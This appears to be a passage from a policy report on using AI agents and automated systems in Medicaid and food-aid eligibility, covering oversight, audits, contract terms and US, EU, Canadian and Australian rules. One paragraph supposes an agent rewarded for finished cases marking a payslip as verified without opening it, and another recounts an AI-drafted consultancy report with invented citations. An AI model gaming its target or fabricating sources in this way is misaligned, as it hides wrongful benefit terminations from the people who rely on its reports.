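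A flaw in one AI model could realistically affect benefit decisions in many states, because Deloitte already has eligibility contracts in at least 25 states and only a few companies make the leading models. A shared model wouldn't fail identically everywhere, since each state would have its own rules, instructions and data. One correction to the model could also reach every state.

### How reliable agents are now

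Tests of agents on other work, such as programming, only roughly predict how well they would handle benefit cases. Agents may do considerably better at Medicaid renewals, which are shorter and more repetitive than most software projects and usually have one right answer under the law. But a caseworker can't test a termination the way programmers can often test code by running it, and can't easily tell a wrong letter from a right one by reading it.

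Agents can also cheat by meeting a target without doing the work it is meant to measure. In a benefits office, an agent whose instructions reward finished cases might mark a payslip as verified without opening it. People do this too, as when IBM's call-centre workers in Indiana recommended premature denials to make their work look timely.

Evidence from benefits work itself would be the most useful, but there is little of it. Nevada told reporters that its food-aid scores had not led to wrongful denials or delays. Nevada and SAS also reported that caseworkers had found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. They gave no figure for households that the state had underpaid, although underpayments are also payment errors.

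### How much a human check adds

Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all rely on employees to catch the software's mistakes, a safeguard that depends heavily on how much time those employees have. In Nevada, a hearing can last up to five hours. The AI drafts a ruling in two minutes, and the state official expected the referee to check it in another three to five. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take three hours to read.

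The official pointed out that the referee had been at the hearing and would know what to look for. That is a fair argument when the hearing was short. After a long one, a referee with five minutes can notice a ruling that seems wrong but can't check whether the draft has left out evidence. Even an hour's review would take less time than writing the ruling from scratch.

Some officials doubt that governments have enough staff for even this. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). His department oversees food aid, but he was talking about government AI in general. He also wanted agents to have minimal privileges and to run alone only where an agency manages the risks well. These limits may protect a computer network, but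 they wouldn't help Ruth, because a renewal agent would have permission to end her coverage.

### Medicare's WISeR model

A contractor that profits from refusals would have less reason to check them carefully. The federal government is testing this kind of arrangement in Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The trial, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in the states of Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

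Under Medicare's WISeR model, companies use AI and other tools to judge whether certain services are medically necessary, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. These reviews don't decide eligibility, so nobody loses Medicare through them. A company earns a share of the spending that its reviews avert. With a hypothetical 10% share, it would earn $1,000 for refusing a $10,000 treatment if the refusal stood, and nothing for approving it.

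CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm any refusal, and it adjusts a company's pay for the quality of its work. It also has good reason to want fewer of these treatments, because some are costly, prone to fraud or of little use to the patient. The clinicians can check requests against Medicare's published criteria, but they work for companies that earn more from refusals. If a state paid for Medicaid renewals this way, the reward would be larger and harder to defend, because ending Ruth's coverage saves money every month whether or not she still qualifies.

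### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Contractors can also use AI in reports meant to check a system. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the rules and software that penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had helped to end Robodebt.

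Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed, which may be true. But neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the officials who accepted the report had checked its sources. False footnotes are different from a wrong decision about someone's benefits, but the department was paying for assurance about a system that can stop people's income.

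Rudge caught the errors because the report was public and he knew the field. Far fewer people would read an agent's summary of Ruth's file. If the summary cited a letter she never sent, one hurried caseworker might be the only person who could notice.

### The case for using agents

AI agents could correct failures of rule-based systems. Carlissa Caudill wrote in the margin of TennCare's form that she had advanced lung disease, and Donna Guyton wrote that her son had once received SSI. Neither note fit a field that the software could use. A language model can read both and suggest which eligibility category to check.

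An AI agent could also explain decisions better than Tennessee's letters with their 95 pages of rules. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is testing a tool with the AI developer Anthropic, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). A caseworker can ask how a change in income would affect a client's food aid and get a plain answer with sources. In Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), Jana Rhyu, who announced the project, says the user gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility." A wrong answer could still lead to a wrong decision, but the caseworker can check the answer against its sources.

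People who apply for benefits need help too. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the food-aid application as full of confusion and accidental mistakes. Dana is exempt from the coming Medicaid work requirement because Leo is under 14, but she may not know that. An agent working for her could tell her, find the payslips and warn her about a deadline. Propel, which makes an app for food-aid recipients, argues for agents that help both caseworkers and the public. It has an interest in selling them, but it also points to a real problem in Arizona, where the food-aid caseload has fallen by nearly half since the 2025 budget law.

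Poor tools could leave people worse off. AARP reported that the Social Security Administration's automated phone service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025. John McGing, a former agency employee, called to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim from his son. KFF Health News reported that the bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

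AI agents may be most useful for checking every denial and termination, very few of which states review by hand. Wrong flags do much less damage here than in a search for overpayments, where someone wrongly suspected of being ineligible may lose coverage. If the software wrongly flags a termination as a mistake, a caseworker spends half an hour confirming that it was correct. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes one possible method, which uses software to compare an agency's stated reasons for a decision with the law. Its designers built the software with appeal rulings from CalFresh, California's food-aid programme.

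In the earlier example, a state ends coverage for 100,000 people in a year, 5,000 of them wrongly. If an agent reviewed every file, including the letters and documents that people sent in, and caught 80% of the wrongful terminations, it would find 4,000 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the 95,000 correct terminations, it would raise 9,500 false alarms. At half an hour per file, staff would need 6,750 hours to recheck all 13,500 flagged files. That is a year's work for just over three people, compared with 24 people to recheck all 100,000 files without the agent. Officials would still have to be willing to look for these errors, even though restoring coverage to the 4,000 people would cost the state money and would not correct any errors that the federal payment reviews count.

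## Contract terms and checks that find and fix errors sooner

The best time for a government to write safeguards into a contract, including those it will need years later, is before it signs, when several companies still want the work and its bargaining power is greatest. The five main cases are better evidence of which faults a safeguard would have caught than of how many errors it would have prevented.

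### Before the launch

In a parallel run, the old process and the new system decide the same cases, but only the old decisions take effect. Staff then examine the disagreements. Arkansas could have compared its formula with the nurses' decisions this way and learned, before cutting anyone's hours of care, that nearly half of recipients would lose some. If a state puts 5,000 renewals through both systems and they disagree on 600, reviewing each disagreement for an hour takes 600 hours of staff time, plus the cost of keeping the old system running.

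A similar comparison in 2014 showed Australian officials that averaging nearly always gave the wrong debt, but they went ahead anyway. A contract should therefore state how much disagreement between the old and new systems will stop a launch. Parallel running has limits. Tennessee's old system could not apply the new federal income rules, and two systems that use the same wrong record will produce the same wrong answer.

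Test cases written by benefits lawyers can catch that kind of error, because lawyers work out the right answer from the law rather than the contractor's specification. The tests have to start with raw records, since Tennessee's rules were often right but lacked the data they needed.

| Test case | Correct result | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with only the federal file that marks her as a disabled widow | Keeps her coverage | Indicators that never load |
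| Sam, with several Social Security claims in the old database | Disabled adult child | Conversion to the wrong category |
| Leo, whose mother has not returned a form | Renewed at once | Decisions made by household |
| Dana, in a month after her job ended | Income of zero | Income averaging |

Paying legal aid lawyers to write 300 test cases, at four hours each and $150 an hour, would cost $180,000. Kentucky paid $522,455 for changes that dealt with one fault. Legal aid lawyers exposed serious faults in the Arkansas and Tennessee systems, which is some evidence that they could write good tests, although finding a fault in a client's file is easier than anticipating it.

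The contractor shouldn't see the test cases, because it could then build a system that passes them but fails on others. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told agencies making federal purchases to use their own test data in independent evaluations and advised them to keep those data from the company.

A staged launch limits how many people a remaining fault can harm, but the government must run two systems for longer. Because Indiana rolled out its system gradually, 33 counties were still on the old process when the state cancelled the contract, but officials had kept adding counties after the first ones ran into trouble. Tennessee moved records in waves, and some errors stayed hidden until the software next checked a person's income. Each stage should last long enough for a group of people to go through a renewal and an appeal, and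 the next should begin only if the error rate is below a limit set in the contract.

### How well people catch software's mistakes

Once the system is live, a caseworker can review each denial or termination before it takes effect. This should stop isolated errors, such as a misread payslip. The review works badly when caseworkers trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

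In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

Research on public services is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence that people don't trust software more than experts, though they might defer too much to both.

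*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. But they had information about the family from the call and other records, while a caseworker who sees only Sam's converted record has nothing to check it against.

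Human review also failed in two of the main cases. Michigan's investigators confirmed many fraud findings that the state later reversed, and Australian staff who acted on averaged debts were expected to accept the average. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. Green wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

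An agency can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting known wrongful terminations in their queue. If it plants 100 and the reviewers catch 60, they would probably stop about 3,000 of 5,000 real ones. The agency must remove the planted cases before any letters go out. Reviewers also need enough time, evidence beyond the software's record, and permission to reject the software's rule as well as its individual decisions. Reviewing 100,000 terminations a year at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours. Budgeting only five minutes each would make the review a much weaker safeguard.

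### How many terminations to audit

Random audits look for errors that people never appealed and reviewers missed. Suppose 2% of terminations are wrong. Each randomly chosen file then has a 98% chance of being correct, and the chance that *n* files contain no errors is:

P(no errors) = 0.98ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

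The state must therefore review 149 files. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see.

Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. A sample of 149 would contain about three errors, and if it contained exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.8%. In a state that ends coverage for 100,000 people a year, that range means between 400 and 5,800 wrongful terminations. An official couldn't tell from that sample whether the problem was small or urgent.

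To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the state needs roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

| Aim, if 2% are wrong | Files to review | Staff time at three hours a file |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 149 | 447 hours |
| An estimate within 1 percentage point | 753 | 2,259 hours |
| An estimate within half a point | 3,012 | 9,036 hours |

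Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files, and the number needed hardly depends on the size of the state. But a general sample may include too few people from a small group. If disabled widows make up 1% of terminations, a sample of 753 would include seven or eight of them, too few to learn much about them. A state worried about people like Ruth should draw a separate sample of 149 from her group.

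Federal rules require states to review 200 negative Medicaid decisions every three years. A state that spread these reviews evenly would take about 27 months to complete 149, longer than the 22 months during which Michigan made automatic fraud findings.

Publishing the audit results would let outsiders compare states and contractors, and would cost little beyond the audit itself. In 2023, CMS asked every state the same question about household renewals and found the same fault in 30 of them. This supports comparing states, but it is weaker evidence that publication alone makes decisions more accurate. The error rates would also need a common definition, since a contractor could otherwise improve its figures by counting only faults in its own code.

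### Stopping, repairing and restoring

An audit does little for people losing benefits if terminations continue while officials discuss it. A contract can give a named official the power to stop terminations immediately, and can require the software to keep approving and renewing people in the meantime. Tennessee's "conversion status" worked this way, and Oregon paused case closures while it rewrote its letters.

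If 1,000 people in one category are due to lose coverage this month and an audit suggests that 30% of them qualify, pausing the terminations for a month keeps 300 eligible people covered. Covering the other 700 for that month, at $500 each, costs $350,000. The federal government would pay part of that but might count the payments as improper, so states should agree on the terms of a pause with CMS in advance.

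To limit arguments over whether a fault is a defect or a new requirement, the contract could make the company pay to fix faults in code, data conversion or data loading, and make the state pay for changes in policy. When they disagree, the company should do the repair first and settle the bill later. Free repairs can still be slow. Deloitte said it had not charged Florida for the fix to new mothers' coverage, but the fix arrived about a year after state officials found the problem. The contract should therefore also set a deadline for each class of fault, with the shortest for faults that end coverage.

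Repairing a fault should include finding everyone it harmed and automatically restoring their benefits. Georgia needed a separate change request for its mass update, and Tennessee relied on complaints from people assigned to the wrong household. CMS's 2023 order restored coverage to nearly 500,000 people without requiring each of them to appeal. Some people whose benefits are restored this way will no longer qualify, but the state can recheck their eligibility while they stay covered.

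### Being able to leave

A government that can replace its contractor can more easily enforce the other terms. Vought requires federal AI contracts to protect against lock-in, for example through knowledge transfer, data and models that another company can use, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices.

Deloitte's failure to pass on its skills to Michigan's staff is the best evidence that contracts should require knowledge transfer and test for it. A contract could require state employees to make one small change to the system each year without the contractor's help, and let the state withhold a payment from the contractor if they can't. The state would have to pay for a few skilled staff who may seem unnecessary while the contractor is doing well.

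The government should own the logs too, because without them nobody can reconstruct an old decision. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) advises federal agencies on when AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as official records. State law governs state records, so a state's contract should list the logs it wants and how long the contractor must keep them.

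### What American federal rules cover

Two memoranda from April 2025 set the main federal policy on using and buying AI. In one of them, M-25-21, the White House budget office (OMB) ordered agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", including testing, monitoring and human oversight. This category includes AI whose output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's access to government services. A system that ended Ruth's coverage by itself would qualify, but an agency might argue that a tool that only flags her case would not, because a caseworker makes the decision.

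The buying memorandum, M-25-22, applies to contracts put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025 and to extensions of older contracts after that date. Besides the terms on lock-in, it requires contracts to let agencies test and monitor a system regularly. It encourages, but does not require, agencies to make companies meet performance standards before installing a new version, or restore the old version if the new one fails.

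Later rules deal mainly with language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, added requirements for federal purchases of these models. Companies must supply documents on training, risks and test results, and give users a way to report problems, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In July 2026, the White House still listed all three memoranda and no newer one on AI.

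These memoranda direct agencies. As JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* points out, purchasing regulations have to change before such directives bind companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause of this kind with effect from 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists its main terms:

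- The government may suspend its use of a language model at any time.
- It may run automated tests of the model's accuracy, bias and safety.
- The contractor must report a change that materially worsens the model's performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards within seven days.
- If the government ends an order because the contractor failed, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the order's value.

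The clause covers AI that the government buys, but usually not AI that a contractor uses internally. It might not cover a consultant who used a chatbot to draft a report, as Deloitte did in Australia.

These rules apply to federal agencies, not to Tennessee's or Michigan's contracts with Deloitte, even though the federal government pays most of the cost of states' Medicaid systems. States can copy the terms, and CMS could make them a condition of the higher funding rates, since it already reviews large contracts. In August 2026 CMS asked for comments on technical standards for Medicaid systems but not on contract safeguards, EconoTimes reported. FAS, a science policy group, warns that protection is uneven even among federal agencies.

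### Europe, Canada and Australia

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, end or reclaim essential benefits. Such systems need risk management, logs, accuracy testing and human oversight. Designers must help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, and public authorities must assess its effect on people's rights before they start using it.

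The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. The definition of AI also leaves a large gap, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Simple averaging like that used in Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act.

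Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, avoids that gap by covering software that makes or supports a federal administrative decision, whatever technology it uses. Departments must publish an assessment that ranks each system from level one to four by its likely impact. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The government must also keep the right to access and test a company's proprietary software, for example for an audit or a court case. The directive doesn't bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

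In November 2023 the Australian government accepted, fully or in principle, 56 of the Robodebt commission's 57 recommendations. It rejected a call to make more Cabinet documents public. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had recommended a consistent law on automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and business rules that independent experts could examine. She also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the law in late 2024.

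If Robodebt's business rules had been published, any lawyer who read them would have seen the income averaging. Another reform addresses unpublished tribunal rulings. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law. Terry Carney's 2017 ruling against averaging would have been a strong candidate for publication under that rule.

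### What the three senators propose

Wyden, Warren and Warnock want CMS to impose tougher standards on Medicaid contractors. Their October 2026 recommendations are proposals with no legal force, and EconoTimes lists five main ones:

- Contractors would report system errors every quarter.
- The public could read their contracts and performance records.
- Independent auditors would examine the systems.
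- Contractors would pay a penalty when a system failure wrongly ends someone's coverage.
- They would repair such failures at no extra cost to the state.

The quarterly reports would depend heavily on what states record. A contractor may not know that a termination was wrong unless the agency tells it how the appeal ended and why. Without random audits, the reports would also miss people who never appealed. Carr notes that the lawyers for people whom MiDAS accused have asked for a related protection, laws requiring public review of automated systems.

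### Would penalties backfire?

Companies will raise their bids to cover the penalties they expect. If a bidder expects to cause 2,000 wrongful terminations, at a penalty of $500 each, it will add about $1 million to its price. A rival that spends $300,000 on better testing and cuts the number to 500 would expect $250,000 in penalties, so it could bid $450,000 less. The state pays more than it would without a penalty, but fewer people wrongly lose their benefits, and those who do no longer bear the whole cost.

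The effect on competition is more worrying because few companies can survive a large, unpredictable bill. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, raised a similar concern about GSA's draft clause. It warned that the burden of compliance could fall unevenly and asked for a phased timetable. GSA later limited which subcontractors had to follow the terms, but Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some who welcomed the final clause still worried about how it would work in practice.

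A cap on total penalties would help smaller bidders, but a company that reached the cap would face no penalty for further errors. The state would then have to rely on its power to halt terminations. Dropping unnecessary requirements for Medicaid experience could increase competition more than dropping penalties, since these requirements already keep companies out.

Penalties can also encourage a company to hide its mistakes. A contract can counter this by charging less for errors the company reports. Suppose the company pays $100 for each error it discloses and $1,000 for each one that auditors find first. If auditors find one hidden error in five, hiding an error costs $200 on average, so disclosing it is cheaper. If they find only one in 20, hiding an error costs $50 on average, so the company saves money by hiding it. The auditors must work for someone other than the contractor. Preferably,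 they should not work only for the officials who run the programme, since Australian officials left PwC's critical report unfinished.

### Terms that AI agents need

Most of these safeguards would work for an AI agent, but several need stricter wording because its behaviour can change without anyone altering a business rule.

| Term | Rule-based system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before each new release | Before any change to the model, its instructions or a connected platform |
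| Retesting | Cases that the changed rule affects | Every type of case, with several runs of each file |
| Logs | Data, rules and software version | Also the instructions, model version, searches and documents |
| Going back | Reinstall the last release | Keep the old model available until the new one passes |
| Halting | Switch off terminations | Also remove the agent's permission to update cases |

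GSA's seven-day notice would be too slow for benefits. In a state that ends coverage for 100,000 people a year, about 1,900 could lose it in the week before the contractor had to report that a new model was worse. The contractor also doesn't have to report a change unless it makes things materially worse. A contractor could reasonably consider the new model in the earlier example an improvement because it made fewer errors overall, even though it made four times as many among disabled widows. A benefits contract should require advance notice of every model change, and results for each category.

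To retest 40 categories with 149 cases in each, a state would need 5,960 cases, far more than lawyers could write from scratch at a reasonable price. The state can instead build up the collection over several years from audited terminations and properly decided appeals, which have known answers. Software can compare most of the agent's results with those answers, leaving people to examine the differences.

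The contractor must get matching promises from the model's developer, because it can't keep an old model running after the developer withdraws it. If the developer won't promise enough time for retesting, the state needs another way to process renewals, such as caseworkers using a rule-based system, and enough trained staff to run it.
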